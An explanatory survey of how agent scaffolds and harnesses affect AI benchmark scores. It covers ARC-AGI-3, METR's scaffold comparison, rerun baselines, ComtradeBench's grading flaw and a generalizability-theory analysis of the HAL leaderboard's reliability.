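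The human testers were about 500 members of the public, and ARC Prize did not select them for skill at puzzles. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes 90-minute sessions at a test centre in San Francisco. Nobody mentioned AI, and each person had one attempt at a game they had never seen. Ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two finished every level. The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means at least two testers solved each game, not that a typical person could solve them all.

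### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

ARC Prize tests models in two scaffolds. Its Standard harness is the same for every provider and lets a model carry forward whatever notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness adds the provider's own features for managing context. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reports GPT-6 Astra's results on the semi-private games at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it replies.

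| Reasoning effort | Standard harness (%) | Provider Adapter harness (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7 | 98.6 | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 | 61.5 |

Comparing runs at the same effort setting isolates the effect of the harness, and the Provider Adapter run scored 36 to 81 points higher than the Standard run in these comparisons. The best scores, 99.9% and 62.7%, are 37 points apart, but they come from different effort settings, so that gap doesn't isolate the harness's effect. Spending can't explain the Provider Adapter run's higher scores, because it was cheaper at every setting. At maximum effort, for example, it cost about $17,000 and the Standard run about $26,000.

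ARC Prize uses a single run for each result, so small differences in the table may be noise, but the gaps between harnesses are much too large and consistent to be noise.

OpenAI had already found a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes two ways the official harness removed information from the model's context. OpenAI's models produce private reasoning before each reply, and the harness discarded this reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind those moves. Once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages, including the model's early moves.

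OpenAI's version turned on two settings, retained reasoning and compaction. Retained reasoning keeps the model's private reasoning in the conversation, so the model can continue a plan instead of working the game out again at each turn. Compaction summarises a long conversation, as Codex does. With both settings on, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates from the official gameplay logs that the average human tester scored 48%.

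OpenAI gives no separate scores for the two settings, but Astra scored 61.5 points higher in the Provider Adapter harness with its effort setting at "none". If that setting switches off private reasoning, there was none to retain, so much of the gain must come from compaction or some other difference in how the harness handles the conversation.

It is also odd that Astra did better in the Standard harness with no reasoning than with low reasoning effort. A model that can't reason privately may write more of its thinking in its visible notes, which the Standard harness preserves. This is a guess, and another run might not show the pattern.

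### A common setup or the developer's own

ARC Prize defends the Standard harness mainly as a matter of fairness. If every model has the same minimal interface, a difference between two models' scores can't be due to one provider's better memory features. ARC Prize also believes a future system with general intelligence should be able to solve the games under these conditions.

*ARC-AGI-3* concludes that gains from specially engineered scaffolds don't carry over to unseen games. ARC Prize hired researchers to build scaffolds around three public games, then tested them on the full public set. With one of these scaffolds, Claude Opus 4.6's score on a variant of one game rose from 0.0% to 97.1%. On another game, it scored 0.0% with or without the scaffold. However, the game with the large gain isn't among the three that the researchers reportedly targeted, so this example looks more like uneven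 transfer than no transfer.

OpenAI argues that evaluators should use the same settings as ChatGPT and Codex, because that is how people use the model. Its models learned to work with their earlier reasoning available, so removing it tests them in unfamiliar conditions. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but retained reasoning and compaction are general features that contain no strategy for these games, so the concern about specially designed scaffolds mostly doesn't apply.

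The minimal setup is not clearly neutral when models are compared with people. Human testers could remember what they had been thinking a move earlier, and the Provider Adapter harness is closer to their situation in that respect. However, the testers had no scratch pad or code interpreter. ARC Prize also ran Astra in PRO-LONG, a scaffold in which it could write programs, and it built maze solvers and models of moving guards. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

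ARC Prize now reports scores from both harnesses and labels them clearly. A buyer who plans to use OpenAI's own interface would learn more from the Provider Adapter score, while someone comparing models from different companies needs to know that the models were tested under similar conditions.

Such labels matter because published claims often mix conditions. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that its open-source kit for building agents raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30.16% to 99.95%. The 99.95% is the vendor's own figure. Its agent could search logs and run scripts, and it wrote 734 scripts "across 25 games", the number of games in the public set. The official leaderboard excludes public games, so the 30.16% must come from other tasks.

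The two scores therefore come from different tasks as well as different scaffolds, so the 70-point difference doesn't measure the scaffold's effect. Correcting for the difference in tasks is difficult because ARC Prize's paper describes the public games as easier than the private ones, while its current testing policy describes them as harder than the semi-private ones. Near-perfect scores on public games are also weak evidence in general, because ARC Prize has released a program that scores 100% on all of them by replaying human moves.

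### METR's comparison of coding scaffolds

METR, a research organisation, got a very different result when it changed scaffolds. Its main measure of AI agents is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes successfully half the time. Critics suspected that METR was underestimating models by testing them in its own general-purpose scaffolds instead of the products that developers had tuned for those models.

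In February 2026, METR tested this with two models. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts, receives the result and acts again. It ran GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe, where one copy of the model gives advice, several others propose actions, and more copies rate the proposals before Triframe carries out the best one. In preliminary measurements, Opus 4.5 had done better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe, so the test compared Claude Code and Codex with METR's stronger scaffold for each model.

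METR judged the difference with a bootstrap, which draws many random samples from the results and repeats the calculation on each. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, which is almost exactly even. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, which favors Triframe but isn't statistically significant.

METR checked whether too few tokens had limited the products' performance. Each model had the same budget in both of its scaffolds, 8 million tokens for Opus 4.5 and 16 million for GPT-5. The performance of Opus 4.5 in Claude Code had not clearly levelled off by the end of its budget, so METR repeated that test with 32 million tokens, and the time horizon barely changed. METR also inspected runs in which a product did much worse than METR's own scaffold, and rescored answers that the checker had rejected only because of extra spaces or line breaks.

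The result is good evidence against a very large advantage for the products, but it is too uncertain to rule out a moderate difference between the scaffolds. METR thinks that small changes to Claude Code, such as prompting it not to give up early, might have helped moderately, and that the specialised GPT-5-Codex model might be better suited to Codex than GPT-5.

The test may also have put the products at a disadvantage. Claude Code and Codex usually work with a person who gives further instructions, whereas METR's agents work alone. GPT-5 in Codex often ended its work by offering to do more, although there was no user to reply. The comparison is therefore better evidence about autonomous work than about how much either product helps a programmer.

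### Reruns as a control

A scaffold comparison needs a baseline for how much results vary between runs when nothing changes. Liu and Han measured this by rerunning the same combinations of model and scaffold. They tested seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode (an open-source coding agent) on SWE-bench Verified. All seven models ran the 45 hardest tasks, and four also ran a larger set of 447, of which 445 could be scored.

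On the hard tasks, rerunning the model and switching scaffolds each changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, while switching models changed 26%. A model also edited much the same files in a new scaffold as it did in a rerun, whereas a different model was more likely to edit other files.

No scaffold was best overall. Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points on average across the four models in the larger set, and the 90% interval excluded differences of more than about one point. Intervals for individual models were wider, but most excluded differences above five points.

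There were two notable exceptions, both involving OpenCode. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode solved 8 to 9 points fewer tasks than the other scaffolds in the larger set. A limit on the length of each response seems to be part of the reason. Unlike Claude Code, OpenCode did not prompt the model to continue when a response reached the limit, and 34 of its attempts ended there. Raising the limit increased OpenCode's successes on the affected tasks from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts, but the improvement was not statistically significant. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard tasks, but the two were less than two points apart in the larger set.

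Liu and Han also calculated that such a test would detect a 13-point difference only about half the time with 45 tasks, and a five-point difference about four times in five with 445. Many published claims about scaffolds are based on single runs with fewer than 445 tasks.

*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali et al., 2026) compares the four scaffolds that come with tau-bench, a test in which an agent serves a simulated customer. Changing the scaffold moved one model's score by as much as 0.267 and altered the ranking of models. But each combination of model and scaffold had only 15 tasks, so the 0.267 change is a difference of four tasks, and it is the largest of several comparisons. The result justifies a bigger test but is weak evidence of the effect's true size.

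### Rankings that change with the scaffold

A larger crossed experiment shows more convincingly that scaffold effects depend on the model. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, tested five models in four general scaffolds on three benchmarks, and added Claude Code for Claude Opus 5 and Codex for GPT-6 Astra. On Terminal-Bench 4, a set of difficult command-line tasks, the two leading models solved these numbers out of 63:

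| Scaffold | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Model ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 36 | 31 | Claude |
| DeepSeek Harness | 22 | 33 | GPT |
| PI | 19 | 38 | GPT |
| openJiuwen | 26 | 34 | GPT |

An evaluator who used only OpenHands would rank Claude first, and one who used any of the other scaffolds would rank GPT first. This reversal may be due to chance. Claude leads in OpenHands by five tasks, or about 8 points, with a standard error of about 9 points if we ignore that both models took the same tasks. Li and colleagues scored only one run of each task, so another run could erase the lead. The gap between the models changes by 38 points between OpenHands and PI, with a standard error of about 12, so chance is a much less likely explanation for that change.

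Li and colleagues read the runs to find out why a scaffold suits one model better than another. PI's command line has no default time limit, and 34 runs got stuck waiting for a command that never finished. GPT set its own time limits on most commands, which may be why such a simple scaffold suited it. OpenHands stops a run when the model repeats the same failing action. This ended 55 runs, 48 of them with Kimi K3, which kept sending an edit command without the text to insert. On all three benchmarks, Kimi did best in openJiuwen, which prompts a model to continue when a limit on output length interrupts it.

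These faults in how the model and the scaffold exchange commands and errors can determine whether a model finishes a task while revealing little about whether it understands the problem. In *When Agents Fail*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore recorded separately whether a run solved the task and whether it ended normally with a result the scorer could use. They tested four scaffolds with four models across six benchmarks. The scaffold in which a model performed best was sometimes not the one in which it finished most reliably.

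*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) found that changing the scaffold changed a model's score by up to 28 points on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that may require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. Starace tested five models in ReAct and in two scaffolds with a separate planning stage, using 53 easier questions and 86 harder ones, with three attempts at each. The 28-point difference was for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions. GPT-5.5's scores varied by 4 points on the easier questions and 6 on the harder ones.

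Two problems make the 28-point gap hard to interpret. ReAct had a full web browser, while the other scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor, so the comparison with ReAct changes the tools as well as the routine. A software fault also interrupted many of the Anthropic runs. When Starace counted interrupted attempts as wrong, the gap for Opus was 14 points. It reached 28 only after he removed the attempts affected by the fault. Removing them is reasonable if the fault occurred at random, but it could bias the comparison if longer or harder attempts were more likely to trigger the fault.

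Part of the gap also comes from how Starace calculated it. He subtracted the worst of three scores from the best, and that difference is nearly always above zero even when the scaffolds are equally good. Reruns would show how large a gap to expect from chance alone.

### When the scaffold does the model's work

A scaffold can also hide differences between models by automating the important decisions. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues found an extreme case in their own benchmark, ComtradeBench. The task is to collect trade records from a faulty data service, which means requesting every page, retrying after errors, removing duplicates and submitting the result. The original scaffold did nearly all of this automatically. Claude and Kimi both scored 97.5, and a simple script with no language model scored 96.8.

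The scoring was faulty too. It checked the format of the submission and the agent's report of its work, but never compared the records with the correct ones. An invented set of records got the same score as the real set.

The researchers separated the two faults by changing the scaffold and the scoring independently, which gave four combinations for seven models. With the original scaffold, all seven models tied under either scoring method because they submitted identical data. With the new scaffold, the models made the decisions, but the original scoring measured their results incorrectly. Useful differences appeared only after both changes. In a wider test of eight models, scores ranged from 0.974 for Claude Fable 5 to zero for two older open models.

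An evaluator who changes the scaffold and corrects the grading at the same time should regrade the old runs under the new rules and compare them with the new runs. Otherwise, if the score rises from 40 to 90, nobody can tell how much of the gain came from the scaffold. If the old runs score 55 after regrading, the corrected grading accounts for 15 points of the gain and the scaffold for the other 35.

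ComtradeBench also shows that a higher score in a more helpful scaffold may contain less information about the model, because the scaffold leaves less for the model to do.

### Why some gaps are large and others small

Lost memory is the best explanation for the ARC-AGI-3 results. The two harnesses differ mainly in what the model can remember, and the games require it to build on earlier discoveries. In software repair, an agent that forgets what it did can reread the files and rerun the tests, but an agent in one of these games can't look up a rule it worked out 50 moves ago unless it wrote the rule down. The Strands agent, which kept a searchable log of the game on disk, fits this explanation, but its result is weak evidence because it was poorly controlled.

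Liu and Han's data support the same distinction. Mini-SWE-agent doesn't shorten its history, so on long tasks the history can exceed the model's context window. This limit ended 11 of 45 attempts in one run with Qwen3.8-27B, but most of those attempts were on tasks that the model also failed in the other scaffolds.

Poor fit between model and scaffold better explains the Terminal-Bench 4 results. A developer's own scaffold is not always the best fit for its model. Claude Code was the best scaffold for Claude on two of Li and colleagues' three benchmarks, but Codex was never the best for GPT. METR's null result is also consistent with this.

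Training can make a model dependent on one scaffold. Liu and Han cite a study in which models fine-tuned on records of work in one scaffold lost as much as 29 points when run in another, while the base models' scores varied far less. A model trained inside its developer's own product may therefore gain skill that is partly specific to that product. In the score equation, some of that gain would count as preparation.

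Weaker models may benefit more from a scaffold, but the evidence is mixed. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Harness Leverage Across Model Size*, compared five scaffolds on 18 tasks with models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. Their own scaffold, Mingbird, had the highest average score at every model size. One of its rules, which blocks repeated actions, raised the smallest model's score by 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1. Without the rule, that model produced no output file on eight of the 18 tasks, a basic failure that left the scaffold a lot of room to improve its score.

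However, Wang and Huang couldn't tell whether the benefit shrinks as models grow, because the trend was distorted by some scaffolds scoring near zero with the smallest model and others reaching the maximum on many tasks with the largest. Starace had predicted that stronger models would be less sensitive to scaffolds, but on the harder questions the strongest Claude model had the largest gap. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 also show that a leading model can depend heavily on its scaffold.

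Ceiling effects explain only a few of the small gaps. In the larger task set, Claude Opus 5.5 solved between 93% and 95% of the tasks in all three of Liu and Han's scaffolds, which left little room for the scaffolds to differ. But most models solved fewer than 60% of the 45 hard tasks and still showed no consistent scaffold effect. On ARC-AGI-3, the ceiling hides differences between effort settings, which span 45 points in the Standard harness but only 3 in the Provider Adapter harness.

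A scaffold is therefore most likely to have a large effect when it removes something the task requires, handles a model's habitual errors badly, or does part of the task itself. Two well-built scaffolds that give a strong model the same basic tools will often produce similar scores, at least in software repair.

### Disclosure and prediction

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue that a score from a long task can't support a comparison between models unless the evaluator says which scaffold produced it. They accept two kinds of comparison. An evaluator can use one scaffold for every model, which gives a clean ranking that applies only to that scaffold. Or an evaluator can test every model in several scaffolds and divide the variation in scores into three parts:

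total variance = variance between models + variance between scaffolds + interaction

The interaction between model and scaffold arises because scaffolds help some models more than others. The larger it is, the less reliably a ranking of models in one scaffold predicts their ranking in another. Estimating it for a whole leaderboard, which is a question of inter-scaffold reliability, requires many more models than most of these experiments include.

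Zhang and colleagues claim that, on long tasks, the scaffold often matters more than the choice between leading models. They report that six leading models scored within 4.9 points of one another on SWE-bench Pro in a standard scaffold, while Claude Opus 4.5 gained 9.5 points when it moved from that scaffold to Claude Code.

That comparison favours their claim, because models chosen for being close in ability will always have a small spread. Liu and Han cite a benchmark with the opposite result, where five scaffolds differed by 4.9 points with the model fixed, while twelve models differed by 16.8 with the scaffold fixed. The relative importance of models and scaffolds depends on which ones a study includes.

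A reader who doesn't know the scaffold can't tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or a scaffold that failed to time out a stuck command. A useful report would give the scaffold's name and version, its tools, its token and time limits, how it handles old messages and its rules for retries. Liu and Han also propose at least one rerun, so that readers can compare the claimed effect with ordinary variation between runs.

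Even with disclosure, the gap between Astra's 99.9% and 62.7% doesn't show which score is the better guide to general ability. The higher score might be better because the Standard harness lacked something Astra needed, or the lower one might be because Astra had less help. Testing predictive validity requires a criterion and scores from many models, and these are two scores from one model.

The gaps between models' scores in different scaffolds can't show which scaffold's ranking will hold on new tasks. Suppose three models score 20, 40 and 60 in a minimal scaffold, and 70, 90 and 80 in their developers' own. With those same scores, they could later complete 30%, 50% and 40% of a set of unfamiliar tasks, which would match the ranking from the developers' scaffolds, or 30%, 40% and 50%, which would match the ranking from the minimal one.

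The choice of scaffold for the new tasks could also decide the result. If the evaluator runs them with retained reasoning and compaction, scores from the Provider Adapter harness have an advantage as predictors because the conditions match. A fair test would run the new tasks in several scaffolds, including some that resemble neither harness, and include enough models scoring below the ceiling for their ranking to be informative.

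## Statistical analysis of agent leaderboards

A scaffold swap usually compares a few models on a few benchmarks, so researchers can't use a single swap to estimate how much of the variation in scores comes from the model, the scaffold, the task, or a particular combination of them. They can estimate this from public agent leaderboards, which already hold results for dozens of models on many kinds of task, often in more than one scaffold.

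### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

The main source for this work is the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), run by a research group at Princeton University. It tests agents on nine benchmarks and reports accuracy and cost. The tasks include finding information on the web, reproducing results from published papers, fixing software bugs and serving airline customers. HAL usually tests models in a general-purpose scaffold and in one or two scaffolds built for the benchmark.

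*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed 29,923 HAL runs with 54 models and 13 scaffolds. It counted the same model at two levels of reasoning effort as two models.

HAL's data have large gaps. The nine benchmarks have 21 benchmark-scaffold pairings, so testing all 54 models in each pairing would take 1,134 combinations. HAL includes 287 of these, or about a quarter. Only nine models appear on every benchmark, and 11 of the 13 scaffolds appear on just one. On USACO, a set of programming contest problems, only one of the 13 models ran in both scaffolds.

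These gaps make simple comparisons misleading. If two models ran only in different scaffolds, an analyst can partly separate the effects of model and scaffold by using other models that ran in both scaffolds, but the reliability of the estimate depends on that overlap.

### Where the variation comes from

Hardy and colleagues divided the variation in single pass-or-fail results among its possible sources. These are the average shares from a version of the analysis that they repeated with each model left out in turn:

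| Source of variation | Share (%) |
|---|---|
| Difficulty of the task | 32.8 |
| Difficulty of the benchmark | 25.9 |
| Scaffold, across all benchmarks | 2.0 |
| Scaffold, on particular benchmarks or tasks | 7.8 |
| Model, across all benchmarks and scaffolds | 3.3 |
| Model, on particular benchmarks or tasks | 2.4 |
| Model, in particular scaffolds | 2.3 |
| Everything else, including chance | 23.6 |

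The 3.3% for models looks tiny, but it doesn't make the leaderboard useless. A hard task is hard for every model, so its difficulty cancels out when all the models attempt it. What can distort a ranking is an advantage that a model has only on certain tasks or benchmarks, or only in certain scaffolds. Together these account for 4.7% of the variation, more than the lasting differences between models. (The small shares depend on the statistical method. The combination of model and task accounts for 0.4% here but works out at about 4% in the main analysis.)

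Scaffolds had a larger effect on which tasks an agent solved than on its overall score. Hardy and colleagues estimated an 84% probability that success on particular tasks varied more with the scaffold than with the model. Two agents with different scaffolds could therefore have the same average score but solve rather different tasks.

### Generalizability theory

These estimates use generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and other psychologists developed for tests of people. If several teachers grade several essays by each student, a student's average mark depends partly on which teachers and essays the school happened to use. Generalizability theory estimates how much each choice affects the marks and predicts how much more reliable they would be with one more teacher or essay.

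For an agent leaderboard, the analyst first has to choose what to rank. To rank models, the formula for one benchmark is

reliability = V(model) / [V(model) + V(model × task)/t + V(model × scaffold)/s + V(residual)/(t × s)]

Each V is a variance:

- V(model) is how much models differ when their performance is averaged over all tasks and scaffolds of the kind tested.
- V(model × task) is how much a model's advantage changes from task to task.
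- V(model × scaffold) is how much its advantage changes from scaffold to scaffold.
- V(residual) is the remaining variation in single results, including chance.

Here t is the number of tasks and s is the number of scaffolds. The formula assumes that every model attempts the same tasks in the same scaffolds, so it omits any benefit that a scaffold gives all models equally, which wouldn't change their ranking.

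Each result is a pass or a fail, so Hardy and colleagues measure performance in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the chance of success. Their statistical model fixes the residual variance on this scale at π²/3, or about 3.29.

As an illustration, let the variance between models be 1, the model–scaffold variance 0.5 and the model–task variance 1. These three numbers are invented to show how the formula behaves. With 50 tasks and one scaffold, the reliability is

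1 / (1 + 1/50 + 0.5/1 + 3.29/50) = 0.63

| Tasks | Scaffolds | Runs per model | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 0.63 |
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 0.66 |
| Unlimited | 1 | Unlimited | 0.67 |
| 50 | 4 | 200 | 0.86 |

Adding tasks barely helps because the model–scaffold variance is divided only by the number of scaffolds. An evaluator limited to 200 runs per model would do much better to run 50 tasks in each of four scaffolds than 200 tasks in one.

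The result changes if the evaluator wants to rank model-scaffold systems, such as a particular model in a particular coding product. Any advantage from the scaffold then counts as part of what the test should measure:

reliability = [V(model) + V(scaffold) + V(model × scaffold)] / [the same sum + (V(model × task) + V(scaffold × task) + V(residual))/t]

If V(scaffold) is 0.5 and V(scaffold × task) is 1, a benchmark with 50 tasks has a reliability of 0.95. The same benchmark could be excellent for choosing a finished product but mediocre for choosing a model to build on.

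### Reliability for models and for systems

In the HAL results, reliability was also higher for ranking systems (0.935 to 0.994) than for ranking models (0.148 to 0.841).

| Benchmark | Models | Scaffolds | Model–scaffold pairs | Ranking models | The same, with unlimited tasks | Ranking systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard (reproducing papers) | 34 | 3 | 56 | 0.841 | 0.892 | 0.972 |
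| SciCode (scientific programming) | 17 | 3 | 37 | 0.811 | 0.840 | 0.975 |
| ScienceAgentBench (data analysis) | 19 | 2 | 25 | 0.628 | 0.683 | 0.987 |
| tau-bench Airline (customer service) | 23 | 3 | 42 | 0.572 | 0.669 | 0.944 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini (software bugs) | 24 | 2 | 26 | 0.543 | 0.552 | 0.993 |
| USACO (programming contests) | 13 | 2 | 14 | 0.375 | 0.377 | 0.994 |
| GAIA (general assistance) | 21 | 2 | 34 | 0.318 | 0.325 | 0.990 |
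| AssistantBench (web research) | 18 | 2 | 30 | 0.182 | 0.210 | 0.935 |
| Online-Mind2Web (live websites) | 13 | 2 | 23 | 0.148 | 0.153 | 0.974 |

Reliability here is the square of the correlation between measured performance and average performance over all comparable tasks and scaffolds. If both are normally distributed, a reliability of 0.841 means that the benchmark ranks a random pair of models correctly about 87% of the time. At a reliability of 0.148, it does so only about 63% of the time.

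The largest gain from unlimited tasks would be 0.097, on tau-bench Airline. The gain on Online-Mind2Web would be 0.005, so tripling that benchmark's size would cost a lot of money and barely improve the ranking of models.

Hardy and colleagues also introduce inter-scaffold reliability, which estimates how similarly two scaffolds would rank the same models on the same tasks:

inter-scaffold reliability = [V(model) + V(model × task)/t] / [V(model) + V(model × task)/t + V(model × scaffold) + V(residual)/t]

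The task term is in the numerator because both scaffolds use the same tasks, so an advantage on those particular tasks makes the two rankings agree. The illustrative numbers give 0.64 with 50 tasks. The estimates for HAL range from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard.

These extremes are very close to the lowest and highest reliabilities for ranking models, 0.148 and 0.841. The two formulas nearly coincide when s is 1, so the figures for ranking models seem to describe a test in a single scaffold. If so, testing in more scaffolds could make the rankings much more reliable. By the same formula, four scaffolds would raise Online-Mind2Web's reliability from 0.15 to about 0.4, which is still poor but far higher than extra tasks could achieve.

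### How much the sparse data can support

The estimates are very uncertain because each benchmark has only two or three scaffolds. The 95% interval for inter-scaffold reliability on Online-Mind2Web runs from 0.004 to 0.577, so the two scaffolds' rankings could be almost unrelated or agree moderately well. Even for CORE-Bench Hard, which has the most data, the interval runs from 0.631 to 0.947.

Some benchmarks provide even less information than their number of scaffolds suggests. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, only two of the 24 models ran in both scaffolds. When a model has run in only one scaffold, nobody can tell whether it did well because it is a good model or because the scaffold suited it. The split between model variance and model–scaffold variance for this benchmark and USACO must therefore depend heavily on the statistical model's starting assumptions. The two benchmarks' middling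 reliabilities may reflect missing data more than any real effect of scaffolds.

The low figures are therefore better evidence that these leaderboards can't rank models reliably than that scaffolds change the ranking. HAL's specialist and general scaffolds also differ considerably, and two well-built general scaffolds might produce more similar results, as they did in Liu and Han's reruns. A leaderboard of closely matched models will have low reliability in any case.

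The estimates also describe rankings on the log-odds scale. Hardy and colleagues found that percentage scores were substantially less reliable on every benchmark, which matters for decisions based on a model's absolute score rather than its rank.

### Combining benchmarks

One way to get more from the existing data is to analyse all nine benchmarks together. This adds terms to the formula for how much a model's advantage varies between benchmarks, and these terms shrink as the number of benchmarks grows. Hardy and colleagues estimate that spreading the same total number of tasks across the nine benchmarks would raise reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75. A second, smaller collection of agent results, the Harbor Index, showed a similar pattern.

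Spreading the tasks out could also save money. The full set of HAL runs cost more than $47,000, whereas Hardy and colleagues calculate that about 14 tasks per benchmark would reach a reliability of 0.71 for $8,144. They also drew 15 tasks per benchmark at random, 500 times, and the resulting rankings had an average rank correlation of 0.93 with the ranking from all the data. This shows that the smaller test would closely reproduce HAL's ranking, but not that HAL's ranking is correct.

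Leaving out CORE-Bench Hard reduced reliability more than leaving out any other benchmark, mainly because its specialist scaffold separated the models clearly. Adding a tenth benchmark that barely distinguishes between models might therefore do little to improve reliability.

### Agreement with outside benchmarks

Evidence of predictive validity has to come from outside the leaderboard. Hardy and colleagues used the combined analysis to estimate each model's general performance, adjusted for the benchmarks, tasks and scaffolds it was tested with. They then ranked the models by these estimates and by plain average scores, and compared both rankings with those on four other agent benchmarks.

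| Outside benchmark | Models | Tau, plain average | Tau, adjusted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL v4 (calling software functions) | 7 | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 7 | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 20 | 0.57 | 0.77 |
| tau²-bench (customer service) | 6 | 0.33 | 0.87 |
| Average | | 0.46 | 0.79 |

The comparison with SWE-bench Verified left HAL's software benchmark out of the ranking, and the comparison with tau²-bench left out HAL's airline benchmark, so that the ranking was not tested on tasks it was based on.

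The adjusted estimate agreed better with all four, which is encouraging, but the samples are very small. Six models make only 15 pairs. Ignoring ties, the difference between 0.33 and 0.87 on tau²-bench comes from four pairs, and the differences on BFCL and Terminal-Bench come from three pairs each. When Hardy and colleagues resampled the models to estimate the uncertainty, all four intervals for the improvement included zero. They also combined the outside results into 52 observations, which gave a tau of 0.63 for the adjusted estimate and 0.43 for the plain average. Many of these observations aren't independent, because they are scores for the same models on different SWE-bench leaderboards.

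The plain average is also a weak baseline. Most models lack scores on some benchmarks, so a model tested mostly on easy ones could have a high average without being better. Some of the improvement may come from correcting for this, and comparing two models by their averages on only the benchmarks they share might work nearly as well.

The outside benchmarks are from about the same period as HAL, so this comparison tests what Cronbach and Meehl call concurrent validity. It is still the closest thing in this analysis to a predictive test. It gives a reason to prefer the adjusted ranking for estimating how a model will do on another agent benchmark, but it doesn't test results in real work.

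### The size of scaffold effects

In *Just a wrapper?*, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues used HAL data on 18 models to measure how much a scaffold changes accuracy and cost. In the most extreme cases, a specialist scaffold matched the accuracy of HAL's general one at about a hundredth of the price. They estimate that the price of a fixed level of AI performance falls about tenfold each year, so a hundredfold saving would equal roughly two years of progress.

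They also found that benchmark and price together explained 52% of the variation in scores (adjusted R²), and that adding the scaffold's identity explained more of the remaining variation than adding the model's. Hardy and colleagues, by contrast, found that neither models nor scaffolds clearly had the larger overall effect.

The two results are compatible because Gundlach and colleagues controlled for price. Better models often cost more to run, so controlling for price may remove some of the difference between models. Their result is useful to someone who wants the best performance for a fixed budget, but it doesn't show that scaffolds matter more than models in general.

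Most of the specialist scaffolds had higher average accuracy than the general one, though some achieved this by using far more tokens. On ScienceAgentBench, every model was cheaper to run and more accurate with the specialist scaffold. On GAIA, the alternative scaffold helped some models and hurt others. Gundlach and colleagues found that rankings changed substantially between scaffolds on most benchmarks but not on SciCode, where Hardy and colleagues also found high reliability.

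This isn't good evidence that specialist scaffolds are better in general, because nearly all the comparisons use the same general scaffold. It requires the model to write Python code for every action, even a web search, which may not suit every model. Claude Code, another general scaffold, did exceptionally well with Claude models on CORE-Bench Hard. Gundlach and colleagues add that the specialist scaffolds may be overfitted to their benchmarks. If so, part of their advantage would count as preparation in the score equation.

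### Predicting a model left out of the analysis

A leaderboard analysis is most useful if it can predict the results of a new model. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (Zhang, Xu and Chen, 2026) tested such predictions on 1,547 attempts at customer service tasks from tau²-bench. Six models attempted 16 tasks in up to seven scaffold configurations. The paper fitted a prediction rule to the results of five models, used it to predict whether the sixth would succeed at each task, and repeated this with each model left out in turn.

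The simplest rule used each model's score on a separate benchmark and three measures of how complicated the task was. More complex rules added measures of planning, tool use and the ability to notice failures, taken either from records of the models' runs or from separate tests.

| Information used | R² | Success ranked above failure | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score and task complexity | 0.152 | 73.4% | 0.204 |
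| The same, plus measures from the models' runs | 0.083 | 71.5% | 0.220 |
| The same, plus separate tests | 0.154 | 74.4% | 0.203 |

The measures from the models' runs made the predictions worse, even though those measures included the sixth model's own results on other tasks. The separate tests improved the predictions so slightly that Zhang and colleagues, who didn't estimate the uncertainty, don't claim a reliable advantage.

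With only six models, this is weak evidence that such measures are useless. The tool-use test was also too easy to separate the models, and a harder one might have been more useful.

The benchmark score was also not enough to predict performance. The simplest rule explained only 15% of the variation, and some of that came from task complexity. Zhang and colleagues don't report a version without the benchmark score, so it's unclear how much the score added. Claude Haiku had a perfect benchmark score but completed none of its 11 attempts in the plainest scaffold, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 96% and completed two-thirds of its 45. Many of Claude Haiku's planned runs are missing, so its failure rate is uncertain, but the benchmark score is still a poor guide to this task because it can't distinguish these two models.

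### What a fully crossed study would need

In a fully crossed study, every model would attempt every task in every scaffold. Evaluators would need general scaffolds that work on all the benchmarks, because a scaffold built for airline customer service wouldn't work for programming contests. They would also have to run each combination more than once. HAL has few repeated runs, so Hardy and colleagues can't separate chance differences between runs from effects specific to a particular combination of model, scaffold and task. Grading some runs twice would show how much of the remaining variation comes from the scoring.

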